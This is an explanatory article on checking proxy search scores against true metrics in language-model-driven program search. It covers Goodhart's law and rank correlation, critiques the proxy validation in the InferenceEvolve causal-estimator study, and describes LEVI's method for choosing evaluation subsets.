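# Checking a search-time proxy score against the true metric in LLM-driven program search

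## How language models search for programs, and what steers the search

Program search is an automated loop in which a large language model proposes programs, a machine runs and scores each one, and the scores determine which programs the loop builds on. Researchers have used such loops to find new mathematical constructions, to speed up the code that trains AI models, and to write better rules for assigning jobs to machines in data centres. The loop can run without anyone reading the programs, but it needs a number for selecting among them, called the search score.

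Ideally, the search score is the true metric, the quantity the user wants the final program to do well on. Often the true metric is hidden, slow or expensive, so the search has to use a proxy, a score that measures something else or estimates the true metric from less information. A proxy can follow the true metric quite closely and still lead the search to the wrong program, so users need a way to check it.

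### One turn of the loop

FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve come up often in this field. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that evolves one short Python function inside an otherwise hand-written program. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes FunSearch's successor, which edits whole files of up to hundreds of lines in any programming language. OpenEvolve is an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, and Hugging Face's *OpenEvolve* (2025) reports that it replicated one AlphaEvolve result, a packing of 26 circles into a square, to within 0.04%.

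The user supplies a starting program, usually a naive one, and an evaluation function that takes a program and returns one or more numbers, where higher is better. If the goal is to find large graphs with some property, for example, the function runs the candidate (any program proposed during the search), checks that the resulting graph has the property, and returns the graph's size.

A turn begins in the archive, the store of earlier candidates and their scores, from which the loop draws one or more parents. FunSearch divides its archive into separate "islands", picks an island at random, and groups the programs there that have identical scores on every input. It then picks group $i$, with average score $s_i$, with probability

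$$P_i = \frac{\exp(s_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/T)}$$

where the temperature $T$ sets how strongly the draw favours high scores. At a low temperature the best group takes nearly every draw.

FunSearch then prompts the model with two parents in order of score, labels the worse one version 0 and the better one version 1, and leaves an empty version 2 for the model to write. AlphaEvolve's prompts usually include the scores themselves, and the model normally replies with edits to the parent. The evaluator runs the new program on a set of inputs and combines the results into a single score, for instance by taking the mean.

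The loop then keeps or discards the program. FunSearch discards programs that exceed their time or memory limits or produce invalid output, and it archives all the others, however badly they score. Some set-ups are stricter. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which concerns code for computing on encrypted data, only top-ranked correct programs go back into the database. FunSearch prunes more harshly at the island level. Every four hours, it empties the half of its islands whose best programs score lowest and reseeds each one with the best program from a surviving island. FunSearch needed on the order of a million samples for its results, while AlphaEvolve needs only a few thousand.

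*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reduces the design to a generator that supplies variation and an evaluator that supplies selection. That summary is fair, but it leaves out how often the search uses the evaluator's score. The score affects which programs become parents, which of them the model sees as the better example, which islands survive, and which program the user receives at the end. If a program's score is too high early on, the search may devote thousands of later samples to its descendants.

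### Why anyone searches on a proxy

Sometimes the true metric cannot be measured. *InferenceEvolve* (2026), for example, evolves methods for estimating causal effects and needs proxies wherever the true outcomes are unavailable.

More often the true metric can be measured, but measuring it thousands of times is impractical. Google could not try every candidate scheduling rule on its live data centres, so AlphaEvolve scored candidates in a simulator fed with historical snapshots of workloads and capacity. Measurements across the fleet after deployment confirmed the simulator's results, and the new rule recovered on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources. Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026), in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, had the same difficulty with solvers for 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for many variables that satisfy a long list of three-part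 conditions. They wanted solvers that stay fast on large problems, but testing at large sizes takes a lot of computation, and a solver that looks fast at 100 variables may be far too slow at 1,000.

The true metric can also be too coarse to steer the search, even when it is exact and quick to compute. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that FunSearch works best with a "rich" score that quantifies improvement, rather than a yes or no. They put theorem proving outside its scope because it is unclear how to give an attempted proof a rich enough score. AlphaEvolve's search for faster matrix multiplication shows one way around the problem. The goal was an algorithm with as few scalar multiplications as possible, but that count changes only in whole numbers. Novikov and colleagues therefore ran each candidate from several random starting points and also scored the fraction of starts that reached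 its best count, so that a candidate that reached a count reliably could beat one that reached the same count by luck.

Google Cloud's documentation for AlphaEvolve turns this into general advice: add secondary or proxy scores even when only one objective matters. Its example is a program that plays a game in a tournament. Many candidates will win the same number of matches, and the loop cannot tell a near miss from a rout. So the documentation suggests

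$$\text{score} = \text{matches won} + w \times \frac{\text{points scored}}{\text{points possible}}$$

with $w$ below 1. The fraction can never exceed 1, so one more win always outweighs any number of points, and the points only break ties. Suppose instead that someone sets $w$ to 10. A program that wins three matches with 60% of the points then scores 9, and beats a program that wins four matches with 45% of the points, which scores 8.5. The documentation warns of exactly this: with bad weights, the search will improve the proxy at the expense of the goal.

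Choosing a search score can take most of the effort. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, found that expert users spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and the scores that would guide the system to valid solutions.

### Three ways a search score departs from its target

A score may measure a different quantity from the one the user cares about. For example, it may measure a program's points when the user cares about wins, or its performance in a simulated data centre when the user cares about a real one. Collecting more data doesn't close this kind of gap, because averaging a program's points over even a million matches still measures points.

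A score may also measure the right quantity on too few cases. AlphaEvolve offers an "evaluation cascade", which gives new candidates a small test first and harder ones only if they do well, so the early results are based on little evidence. Here, adding cases helps if they are the right kind, because the untested cases may differ systematically from the tested ones. When FunSearch evolved rules for packing items into bins, it trained on generated problems of one size, matching the smallest of four standard test sets. The evolved rule did even better on the larger sets, using 5.30% more bins than a theoretical minimum on the smallest set and 2.47% more on the largest. The classic "best fit" rule went from 5.81% to 4.94%. Small cases were a good guide to large ones there, but Zhang and colleagues had no assurance that the same would be true for 3-SAT.

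Finally, the score may measure the right quantity on enough cases, but the search can overfit to them, which means that programs improve on the scored cases without improving on new ones. If a program is written without access to a set of a hundred test problems, its average on them is a fair estimate of how it will do on similar problems. After a thousand rounds of selection on the same hundred, the surviving program's average is partly due to how well it suits those particular problems. This can happen even without access to the test cases, because each round of scores reveals a little information about them.

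Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, looked for overfitting in programs that four search systems had evolved for programming-contest problems. The systems selected programs by their public scores, and the researchers later rescored the successive best programs on the contest's private tests. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. That percentage is rough, because the study had only 30 run-problem pairs across the four systems, so 30% may mean only two or three problems per system. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 even though its public score had risen.

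These gaps have different remedies: measuring a better-chosen quantity, scoring on more cases, or scoring on fresh cases. Many proxies have more than one gap.

### Goodhart's law

The general warning about relying on a proxy comes from monetary economics. Around 1970 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, helped to estimate how much money people in Britain would want to hold at given incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used it as one argument for lifting direct controls on bank credit, but it broke down within a couple of years. Similar relationships became unreliable in most developed countries at the time. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalls that the worst breakdown was almost always in the relationship for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. Drawing on this, he wrote in a "jocular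 footnote" for a 1975 conference that whenever a government relies on an observed statistical regularity for control, "that regularity will collapse".

The familiar form of Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with a reformulation in 1996 and Marilyn Strathern with popularising the law a year later. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a milder version, in which a metric can improve a system until people use it so heavily that further optimisation is ineffective or harmful. This version is more useful for program search because it allows for a proxy that helps for the first fifty rounds and hurts after that.

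A correlation between the proxy and the true metric is the kind of statistical regularity Goodhart described. Someone observes it on one set of programs, and the search then relies on it to select programs by their proxy scores.

### Measuring how well two scores agree

The obvious way to check a proxy is to compute both scores for some programs and measure how well the scores match, usually with correlations. Let program $i$ have proxy score $x_i$ and true score $y_i$, with means $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$.

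Pearson correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation. Spearman correlation is the same formula applied to ranks, so it ignores the size of the gaps and asks only whether the two scores put the programs in a similar order. Pairwise rank agreement is simpler still: take every possible pair of programs and count the share that both scores put in the same order. (Kendall's $\tau$, a common alternative, is the share of pairs in agreement minus the share in disagreement.)

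The correlation usually comes with a p-value, which is the probability of getting a correlation at least as far from zero as the observed one if the two scores were unrelated. The p-value is not the probability that the proxy is bad.

Here are five made-up programs.

| Program | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.75 |
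| E | 0.90 | 0.65 |

The Pearson correlation is about 0.86. The two rankings differ only in the order of D and E, so nine of the ten pairs agree and the Spearman correlation is 0.90. The five true scores could be ordered against the proxy scores in 120 ways. Five of these give a Spearman correlation of 0.90 or higher and five give −0.90 or lower, so the p-value is 10/120, or about 0.08. That misses the customary threshold of 0.05 only because there are so few programs, and most people would call this a good proxy.

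The proxy ranks E first, with a true score of 0.65, even though D has a true score of 0.75. D and E are the only pair it misorders, but their order decides the winner, and none of the summaries gives that pair extra weight.

The proxy's errors affect a running search before the final choice. Suppose the loop draws parents from these five programs using FunSearch's formula at a temperature of 0.1. If it selects on the true metric, D gets about 57% of the draws. With the proxy, D gets 23% and E gets 64%, so most new programs descend from E, even though D scores higher on the true metric.

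Something similar happened in the 3-SAT search. One score, written by experts, fitted curves to a solver's running times and extrapolated to 2,000 variables. Across the full archive of 414 solvers, it had a Spearman correlation of 0.961 with a consensus ranking that Zhang and colleagues built from 42 different scores. Yet the solver it ranked second was 172nd in the consensus. That solver ranked high on the expert score because its curve was nearly perfect at small sizes, but nobody had tested it beyond 320 variables. A solver that had already handled most test problems at 1,810 variables ranked sixth on the same score. Both rankings are proxies, so the 0.961 doesn't directly measure agreement with the true metric, and the solver ranked 172nd might have turned out well. Still, two scores can agree closely across an archive and disagree sharply about a program near the top, where the search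 is focused.

So a high correlation, even a significant one, does not settle the matter. What evidence would justify trusting a proxy to steer a search?

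## A case in detail: evolving causal estimators when the true effect is hidden

*InferenceEvolve*, by Can Wang, Hongyu Zhao and Yiqun Chen, is a useful case because it reports its proxy's correlations with the true metric, along with the sample sizes and p-values. The researchers used program search to write causal estimators, which are programs that take records of people, some of whom received a treatment, and estimate how much difference the treatment made. The true effect is unknown in real data, so they worked on benchmarks where they knew it. Some of their searches selected programs by the true error, and others used only a proxy that can be computed from real data.

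### Why nobody can observe a treatment effect

In the 1970s the National Supported Work programme gave Americans with very poor job prospects up to 12 months of training. Suppose one man took the training and earned $10,000 in 1978. The effect of the training on him is that amount, $Y(1)$, minus what he would have earned that year without it, $Y(0)$. Nobody can observe his $Y(0)$ because he took the training, and for a man who stayed out of the programme the missing number is $Y(1)$. Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, follow Paul Holland in calling this the "fundamental problem of causal inference".

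The average effect is easier to estimate. The programme assigned people at random to training or to a control group, so the two groups were alike on average, and the difference between their average earnings estimates the average effect. In a 1986 study, the economist Robert LaLonde estimated it at about $886 for men. He then replaced the control group with men from national surveys to test whether the statistical methods of the day could recover the same number without an experiment, and mostly they couldn't. The surveyed men had earned about $14,000 or $19,000 in 1975, depending on the survey, against $3,000 for the men in the experiment, and the adjusted estimates were often large and negative. LaLonde could tell that these were wrong only because he could compare them with the experimental result, which itself couldn't show how much any particular man gained.

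### Four benchmarks with known answers

Semi-synthetic benchmarks get round the problem by keeping real people's characteristics and simulating their treatments and outcomes. Dorie, Hill and colleagues (2017) built one for a competition at the 2016 Atlantic Causal Inference Conference, which they describe in *Automated versus do-it-yourself methods for causal inference*. They took 4,802 records with 58 variables from a large study of pregnancies, as if to investigate how birth weight affects a child's IQ. Then they wrote formulas that determine who gets the treatment and what each person's outcome would be with and without it. The organisers therefore know everyone's effect, but an estimator is given only one outcome per person. By changing the formulas, for instance to make the outcomes less linear or to treat more people, they produced 77 scenarios, and they simulated each one 100 times.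 Each simulated dataset, with its own known answer, is called a replicate.

*InferenceEvolve* draws on this benchmark, ACIC 2016, but uses only five kinds of simulated data with 40 replicates of each. Its other three benchmarks are:

- IHDP, which takes 25 characteristics from the Infant Health and Development Program, a trial of early support for premature babies, and simulates the outcomes.
- LaLonde, which goes back to the job-training data and has eight characteristics per person, including earnings in 1974 and 1975. The real data can't supply individual effects, so this benchmark needs a simulated part too, and the researchers count it among their semi-synthetic datasets.
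- ACIC 2022, from a later competition at the renamed American Causal Inference Conference. Mathematica, a research organisation, designed the datasets to resemble evaluations in US health care. Jennifer Hill's announcement, *Welcome to the American Causal Inference Conference 2022 Data Challenge!* (2022), mentions thousands of them with "hidden causal impacts" baked in. Each row describes one medical practice in one year, with its average monthly spending per patient.

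On IHDP, LaLonde and ACIC 2016, an estimator has to return an effect for every person and an average effect for the whole dataset. The usual measure of error in the individual effects, which *Data-Driven Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2023) explains, is PEHE, short for "precision in estimation of heterogeneous effects". Despite the name, lower is better. If person $i$ has true effect $\tau_i$ and the program estimates $\hat\tau_i$, then

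$$\sqrt{\text{PEHE}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (\hat\tau_i - \tau_i)^2}$$

The error in the average treatment effect, or ATE error, is the absolute difference between the estimated average effect and the true one. It can be zero even when $\sqrt{\text{PEHE}}$ is large. For example, if two men have true effects of $0 and $2,000 and a program estimates them as $2,000 and $0, the ATE error is zero but $\sqrt{\text{PEHE}}$ is $2,000.

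In ACIC 2022, the task is to estimate the average effect on the practices in the programme, weighted by their number of patients, with a 90% interval. The metrics are the root mean squared error (RMSE) of the estimate across replicates and the interval's coverage, which is the share of replicates in which the interval contains the true effect. Coverage should be close to 90%, and a program with much lower coverage understates its uncertainty.

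The researchers combined each pair of metrics into one score. For the three benchmarks with individual effects, the true score is

$$S = \frac{1}{1 + \log(1+\sqrt{\text{PEHE}}) + \lambda \log(1 + \text{ATE error})}$$

with both errors averaged over the replicates that the search can use. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much the average effect matters, and the researchers tried 0.2, 1 and 5. In one ACIC 2016 run with $\lambda = 0.2$, the best program had a $\sqrt{\text{PEHE}}$ of 1.028 and an ATE error of 0.105, which gives 0.579. The ACIC 2022 score has the same form, with RMSE in place of $\sqrt{\text{PEHE}}$ and the relative gap between coverage and 90% in place of the ATE error.

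Higher is better in both cases, but the prompts for IHDP and ACIC 2016 included the instruction "Minimise score". The loop still kept the high-scoring candidates, so the mistake may not have done much harm.

### Building a proxy from observed data

An estimator can predict people's earnings well and still get the effect of a training course wrong, because schooling and past earnings can explain far more of the variation in earnings than the course does. Predictive accuracy on observed outcomes is thus an unreliable score for estimators when the true effects are unknown. For this reason, *In Search of Insights, Not Magic Bullets* (2023) concludes that evaluating effect estimates directly requires constructing a surrogate for the true effect.

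The surrogate in *InferenceEvolve* is the doubly robust pseudo-outcome, a number that the evaluator computes for each person from observed data. The evaluator splits the people in a replicate into two halves, or folds. For the people in each fold, it fits these models on the other fold:

- two outcome models, $\hat\mu_1(x)$ and $\hat\mu_0(x)$, which predict earnings with and without training for someone with characteristics $x$;
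- a propensity model, $\hat e(x)$, which predicts the probability that such a person takes the training;
- a main-effect model, $\hat m(x)$, which predicts earnings without regard to training.

Fitting on the other fold matters because a flexible model can partly memorise the earnings it is trained on, which would make the gap between a man's predicted and actual earnings misleadingly small. For the outcome models, the researchers used ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large coefficients, and boosted decision trees, which can fit more complicated patterns. They kept the propensity between 0.05 and 0.95.

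Let $Y_i$ be the actual earnings of person $i$, and let $\hat\mu_1$, $\hat\mu_0$ and $\hat e$ be the models' predictions for someone with that person's characteristics. The pseudo-outcome is

$$\tilde\tau_i = \begin{cases} \hat\mu_1 - \hat\mu_0 + \dfrac{Y_i - \hat\mu_1}{\hat e} & \text{if the person took the training} \\[2ex] \hat\mu_1 - \hat\mu_0 - \dfrac{Y_i - \hat\mu_0}{1 - \hat e} & \text{if not} \end{cases}$$

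Take the man who earned $10,000 after training. Suppose the models predict that someone like him would earn $9,000 with training and $7,000 without it, and has a 0.25 chance of taking it. His pseudo-outcome is

$$\tilde\tau = 9{,}000 - 7{,}000 + \frac{10{,}000 - 9{,}000}{0.25} = 6{,}000$$

The outcome models estimate that training raised his earnings by $2,000, and the correction adds $4,000 because he earned $1,000 more than predicted. The total of $6,000 is probably a terrible estimate for this one man, because the correction is only meant to work on average.

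Suppose the prediction of $9,000 is wrong and men like him really average $8,500 after training, so the outcome models overstate the effect by $500. Trained men like him fall short of the prediction by $500 on average, and dividing by 0.25 makes their average correction −$2,000. Only a quarter of men like him take the training, so the average correction across all of them is −$500, which cancels the mistake. This works because the propensity was right. If the outcome models are right instead, the corrections average out to zero even with a wrong propensity. Imbens and Xu explain this property, called double robustness, which means that in large samples only one of the two kinds of model has to be correct. If the models are right, the average pseudo-outcome among people with given characteristics equals their true average effect, which is why *Empirical Analysis of Model Selection for Heterogeneous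 Causal Effect Estimation* (2022) treats pseudo-outcomes as reasonable stand-ins for the truth.

Double robustness doesn't help if trainees differ from other people in some way that nobody recorded, such as motivation. Dorie and colleagues built ACIC 2016 so that the recorded characteristics are always sufficient to adjust for differences between groups. The real job-training data probably lack that property. Imbens and Xu compared trainees with surveyed men and estimated the training's "effect" on earnings from before it began, which should be zero. The results generally did not support the assumption that the recorded characteristics were sufficient. Agreement between the proxy and the truth on ACIC 2016 is therefore weak evidence that they would agree on data with unrecorded differences.

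Noise is a problem even when the assumption holds. A perfect estimator would give the man in the example the true average effect for men like him, perhaps $2,000, and the proxy would count that as a $4,000 error. Suppose the noise in the pseudo-outcomes has a typical size of 5 in the benchmark's units and is unrelated to a program's estimates. A program with a true error of 1 then has a proxy error of $\sqrt{5^2+1^2} \approx 5.10$, and a program with a true error of 2 has $\sqrt{5^2+2^2} \approx 5.39$. The proxy ranks the two programs correctly, but doubling the true error raises the proxy error by only about 6%. The noise may also be related to the estimates, because candidates receive the same outcomes and treatment records that the evaluator uses to build the pseudo-outcomes.

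### Three terms and their weights

The evaluator then computes the RMSE between a candidate's estimates $\hat\tau_i$ and the pseudo-outcomes $\tilde\tau_i$ across people, which stands in for $\sqrt{\text{PEHE}}$. It also averages the pseudo-outcomes to get a reference value $\hat\tau_{\text{AIPW}}$ for the average effect, and takes the distance between this value and the average of the candidate's estimates.

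The remaining term, the R-loss, doesn't use pseudo-outcomes. It starts from $u_i$, the gap between a person's earnings and the prediction $\hat m(x)$, and measures how much of that gap the candidate's estimated effect leaves unexplained. Let $v_i$ be $1-\hat e$ for someone who took the training and $-\hat e$ for someone who did not. Then

$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left(u_i - v_i\,\hat\tau_i\right)^2}{\text{Var}(Y)}$$

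For the man in the example, $\hat m$ should be about $7,500, since a quarter of men like him would average $9,000 and the rest $7,000. He earned $2,500 more than that. If a candidate estimates his effect at $2,000, that estimate accounts for $(1-0.25) \times 2{,}000 = 1{,}500$ of the gap and leaves $1,000 unexplained. The evaluator squares the unexplained amount, averages the squares over everyone, and divides by the variance of earnings so that the units cancel.

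Finally, the evaluator squashes each term to a value between 0 and 1 with $\phi(x) = \log(1+x)/(1+\log(1+x))$ and adds them up:

$$L = 0.5\,\phi(\text{RMSE}) + 0.3\,\lambda\,\phi(|\hat\tau - \hat\tau_{\text{AIPW}}|) + 0.2\,\phi(R), \qquad S_{\text{proxy}} = \frac{1}{1+L}$$

Suppose a program has an RMSE of 2, misses the reference average by 0.1, and has an R-loss of 0.5. With $\lambda = 1$ its loss is about 0.346 and its proxy score 0.743.

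The weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 hold only when $\lambda$ is 1. When $\lambda$ is 0.2, the average effect has a weight of 0.06, and when $\lambda$ is 5, it has a weight of 1.5, more than the other two terms together. The researchers don't derive the three weights, and the true score has no counterpart to the R-loss. So even with perfect pseudo-outcomes, the proxy score would not equal the true score, though the two could still rank programs similarly.

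### A separate proxy for ACIC 2022

ACIC 2022 follows the same practices over several years, so an estimator can compare how spending changed in each group. Suppose monthly spending per patient rises from $900 to $950 at practices in the programme and from $880 to $960 at the others. Spending rose by $50 in the programme group and $80 in the other, so the difference-in-differences estimate is that the programme cut monthly spending by $30 per patient.

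The researchers used a doubly robust version. They fitted outcome models to the comparison practices before and after the programme began, fitted a propensity model with the same limits of 0.05 and 0.95, and combined them into one estimate per replicate. This estimate, $\hat\tau_{\text{DID}}$, is the target that replaces the hidden effect. The loss is

$$L = 0.6\,\phi\!\left(\overline{|\hat\tau-\hat\tau_{\text{DID}}|}\right) + 0.25\,\lambda\,\tilde C + 0.15\,\phi(\overline{W})$$

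where the bars denote averages over replicates and $W$ is the width of the candidate's interval. The middle term, $\tilde C$, depends mainly on the hit rate, the share of replicates in which the interval contains the target. A hit is not quite the same as covering the true effect, because the target is an estimate and can be wrong too.

A program could achieve a 100% hit rate by reporting enormous intervals. That is only ten points above the desired 90%, so the gap alone would barely penalise it, which is why the loss includes the width. When there are enough replicates, the researchers also make $\tilde C$ a 70:30 blend of the hit-rate gap and a check on whether the width is plausible. For example, if the targets have a standard deviation of 20 across replicates, a 90% interval should be about $2 \times 1.645 \times 20 \approx 66$ wide. A program whose intervals average 100 is therefore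 about 52% too wide.

The error term has the largest weight, but the squashing function flattens it. An average error of $30 gives $\phi = 0.774$ and one of $15 gives 0.735, so halving the error lowers the loss by only about 0.024. If $\lambda$ is 1 and the hit-rate gap alone determines $\tilde C$, raising the hit rate from 40% to 90% lowers the loss by roughly 0.13. At the error sizes typical of this benchmark, the search may well have been able to lower the loss more by improving a program's intervals than by improving its estimates.

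### How the researchers ran the searches

The researchers built their system on OpenEvolve. Each run lasted 100 iterations, with one new candidate per iteration and a checkpoint every five. GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Flash Preview wrote about 80% of the candidates in a run, and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the rest. The evaluator first ran each candidate on about a tenth of the training replicates, mainly to filter out programs that crashed, and then scored the remaining candidates on all the training replicates.

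In the main analysis, the search could use only 20% of the replicates. After the search ended, the researchers scored the final program on the other 80%.

| Benchmark | Training replicates | Held-out replicates |
|---|---|---|
| IHDP | 5 | 20 |
| LaLonde | 10 | 40 |
| ACIC 2016 | 20 | 80 |
| ACIC 2022 | 30 | 120 |

The 96 truth-guided runs selected programs by the true score on the training replicates. They covered every combination of four benchmarks, two main language models, three values of $\lambda$, two ways of splitting the replicates (20:80 and 50:50) and two random seeds. The 48 proxy-guided runs, 12 per benchmark, repeated the 20:80 half of that design with the proxy as the search score. Their final programs were competitive on some benchmarks and poor on others.

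### The published correlations

The researchers checked the proxies against the true metrics and published these results:

| Benchmark | What they compared | Correlation | n | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IHDP | Combined proxy score and combined true score | 0.97 | 4 | 0.03 |
| LaLonde (normalised) | Combined proxy score and combined true score | 0.77 | 4 | 0.23 |
| ACIC 2016 | Combined proxy score and combined true score | 0.50 | 3 | 0.67 |
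| ACIC 2022 | Hit rate and true coverage | 0.99 | 76 | $1.3 \times 10^{-67}$ |

The ACIC 2022 figure is a Spearman correlation across checkpoints, while the others are Pearson correlations across final runs. It also shows only that programs whose intervals often contain the difference-in-differences target tend to have intervals that often contain the true effect. The researchers call the hit rate "the strongest single ACIC proxy signal" and describe the width terms as safeguards that they did not validate in the same way. But they gave the hit rate a smaller nominal weight than the error term. They published no correlation for the error term or for the combined ACIC 2022 score that guided the search.

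For the other benchmarks, it is unclear what each data point represents. The researchers describe the points as "matched" final runs, which could mean that they computed both scores for the final program of each proxy-guided run. The correlation would then measure whether the two scores agree about the same programs. But "matched" could also mean that they paired the proxy score from a proxy-guided run with the true score from a truth-guided run with the same settings. Each point would then combine two different programs, and a high correlation would show only that settings that do well under one score also do well under the other.

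They also don't explain why they used three or four points when they had 12 proxy-guided runs per benchmark. Two language models and two seeds at a single value of $\lambda$ would give four points, which matches IHDP and LaLonde but not ACIC 2016. According to a footnote, the ACIC 2016 points come from two standard runs and one extra run with a "cross-fitted ensemble" proxy. The published recipe also includes cross-fitting in the standard proxy, so it is unclear how the extra run differed. If it used a different formula, one of the three ACIC 2016 points belongs to a different proxy.

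It matters whether the points share a value of $\lambda$, because $\lambda$ appears in both scores. Suppose a program has the ACIC 2016 errors given earlier and the proxy terms from the worked example. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.2 to 5 lowers its true score from 0.579 to 0.453 and its proxy score from 0.755 to 0.690, although the program hasn't changed. A few points like these would produce a positive correlation from the formulas alone. The researchers warn against comparing combined scores across values of $\lambda$, but they don't list the values used for the validation table.

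The origin of the 76 ACIC 2022 checkpoints is also unclear. A run of 100 iterations with a checkpoint every five yields about 20, so the 12 proxy-guided runs should have yielded about 240. The researchers don't say which runs the 76 came from, or whether those runs were proxy-guided.

Computing both scores for all 12 proxy-guided programs on each benchmark at one fixed $\lambda$ could settle most of this. The researchers say their public code repository contains the configuration of every run and the evolved program at every checkpoint, which would make this possible. A later version of the paper, *Towards Automated Causal Effect Estimation with Self-Evolving AI*, appears in the programme of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. In its abstract, the researchers no longer call their proxies "robust", as they did in April, and report only "competitive results in settings with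 estimated rewards".

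## First standard: the proxy ranks programs as the true metric does

People who defend a proxy usually offer evidence that it ranks programs in nearly the same order as the true metric, that searches guided by it find good programs, or that the winning program passes a test the search never saw. Most combine these kinds of evidence, but a proxy can do well by one standard and badly by another, so it helps to judge each separately. Rank agreement has the simplest argument behind it. The correlations in *InferenceEvolve* are roughly this kind of evidence, though three of the four compare the values of the scores and not just their order.

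### Why order might be enough

Suppose three programs have true scores of 60, 70 and 80, and proxy scores of 12, 15 and 31. Every proxy score differs from the true score, but the order is the same, so a search loop that keeps the better of any two programs will make the same choices with either score.

This standard is exactly right for loops that select by rank, such as those that pick three programs at random and build on the best. It is only roughly right for FunSearch, whose selection formula also depends on the gaps between scores. A proxy that doubles every score preserves the order but has the same effect as halving the temperature, so the top programs are drawn more often. The user can undo that by raising the temperature, though changing the temperature cannot fix a wrong order.

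Checking the order can also take little time compared with searching on the true metric. In *Evolving Semantic Indexes for Generative Retrieval*, Nian, Jiang and colleagues (2026) evolved programs that assign identifiers to documents, for a kind of search engine in which a language model answers a query by generating a document's identifier. Testing a set of identifiers required training a billion-parameter model on it, which took five hours. Their proxy was a model with about a million parameters, which took 20 minutes to train. For 100 candidates, the proxy takes 33 hours of training instead of 500.

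They checked the proxy by training both models on the identifiers from each of 21 programs. Training the large model took five hours per program, or about 105 hours in total. Each model was scored by the share of relevant documents that appeared in its top 100 results, and the two models' scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.90. The values themselves were far apart. In the main experiments, the starting program scored about 52% with the small model and 86% with the large one.

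The check needs true scores for some programs. When the true metric is unavailable, as it is for causal effects in real data, researchers can only measure agreement on a benchmark with known answers and hope the agreement also holds on the real data.

### Choosing examples that preserve the order

*LEVI* (Tanveer, 2026), an open-source program-search system, bases a proxy directly on the argument about order. It uses this proxy mainly for prompt optimisation, where the candidates are written instructions for a language model. Each candidate normally has to run on every example in a validation set, and each run, called a rollout, costs money. LEVI looks for a small subset of examples that would rank the candidates in the same order as the whole set.

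It begins by asking a language model for a few seed prompts. Each request includes the earlier attempts and an instruction to do something different, and LEVI keeps the weak seeds as well as the strong ones. It runs every seed on every example and records the scores in a matrix, with a row for each prompt and a column for each example. Then it builds the subset $S$ one example at a time, each time adding the example $j$ with the highest value of

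$$\text{score}(j \mid S) = 0.5\,R(S\cup\{j\}) + 0.5\,A(S\cup\{j\}) - 0.15\,C(j,S)$$

- $R$ is rank faithfulness, the share of pairs of seeds that the subset puts in the same order as the full set. A pair that ties on both counts as agreement, and a pair that ties on only one gets partial credit.
- $A$ is separation, the average normalised standard deviation of the chosen columns. It is low when the seeds all do about equally well on the chosen examples.
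- $C$ is redundancy, the average absolute Pearson correlation between the new column and the columns already in the subset.

The weights are the same on every benchmark. Here is a made-up matrix with four seed prompts and four examples, where 1 is a pass and 0 is a failure.

| Prompt | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
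| X | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

Suppose that a one-sided tie earns half credit, and that the normalised standard deviation is 1 for the first three examples and 0 for example 4, which every prompt passes. Example 1 on its own orders four of the six pairs correctly and ties the other two, so $R = 5/6 \approx 0.83$. There is nothing in the subset yet for it to duplicate, so its score is $0.5 \times 0.83 + 0.5 \times 1 \approx 0.92$. Example 2 has the same score, example 3 gets 0.83 because it reverses X and Y, and example 4 gets 0.25. Say LEVI takes example 1. The options for the next step are:

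| Add | $R$ | $A$ | $C$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 2 | 0.83 | 1 | 1 | 0.77 |
| Example 3 | 0.92 | 1 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Example 4 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.67 |

The correlation for example 4 is undefined because its column never varies, so the table shows it as 0. LEVI adds example 3 to the subset. On examples 1 and 3, the four prompts average 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The subset gets two of the four averages wrong and ties X and Y, but it doesn't put any pair in the wrong order, and it halves the number of rollouts.

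In the real experiments, LEVI used five seed prompts and kept 30 or 40 examples. Five prompts form only ten pairs, so many subsets will probably rank the seeds perfectly, and the choice among them depends on the other two terms.

Tanveer tested the method on a matrix of 24 prompts and 150 problems from IFBench, a benchmark of instruction following. For each of 60 random splits, Tanveer used some prompts as seeds to choose a subset of the problems, then measured how well that subset ranked the other prompts. The average Spearman correlation was about 0.61 with five seeds and 35 problems, and it reached 0.70 at the best setting. If the scores are roughly normal, 0.61 means that a little over 70% of pairs are in the right order. That is well short of the near-perfect agreement assumed in the argument from order, but a search of 50 candidates takes about 2,500 model calls instead of 7,500.

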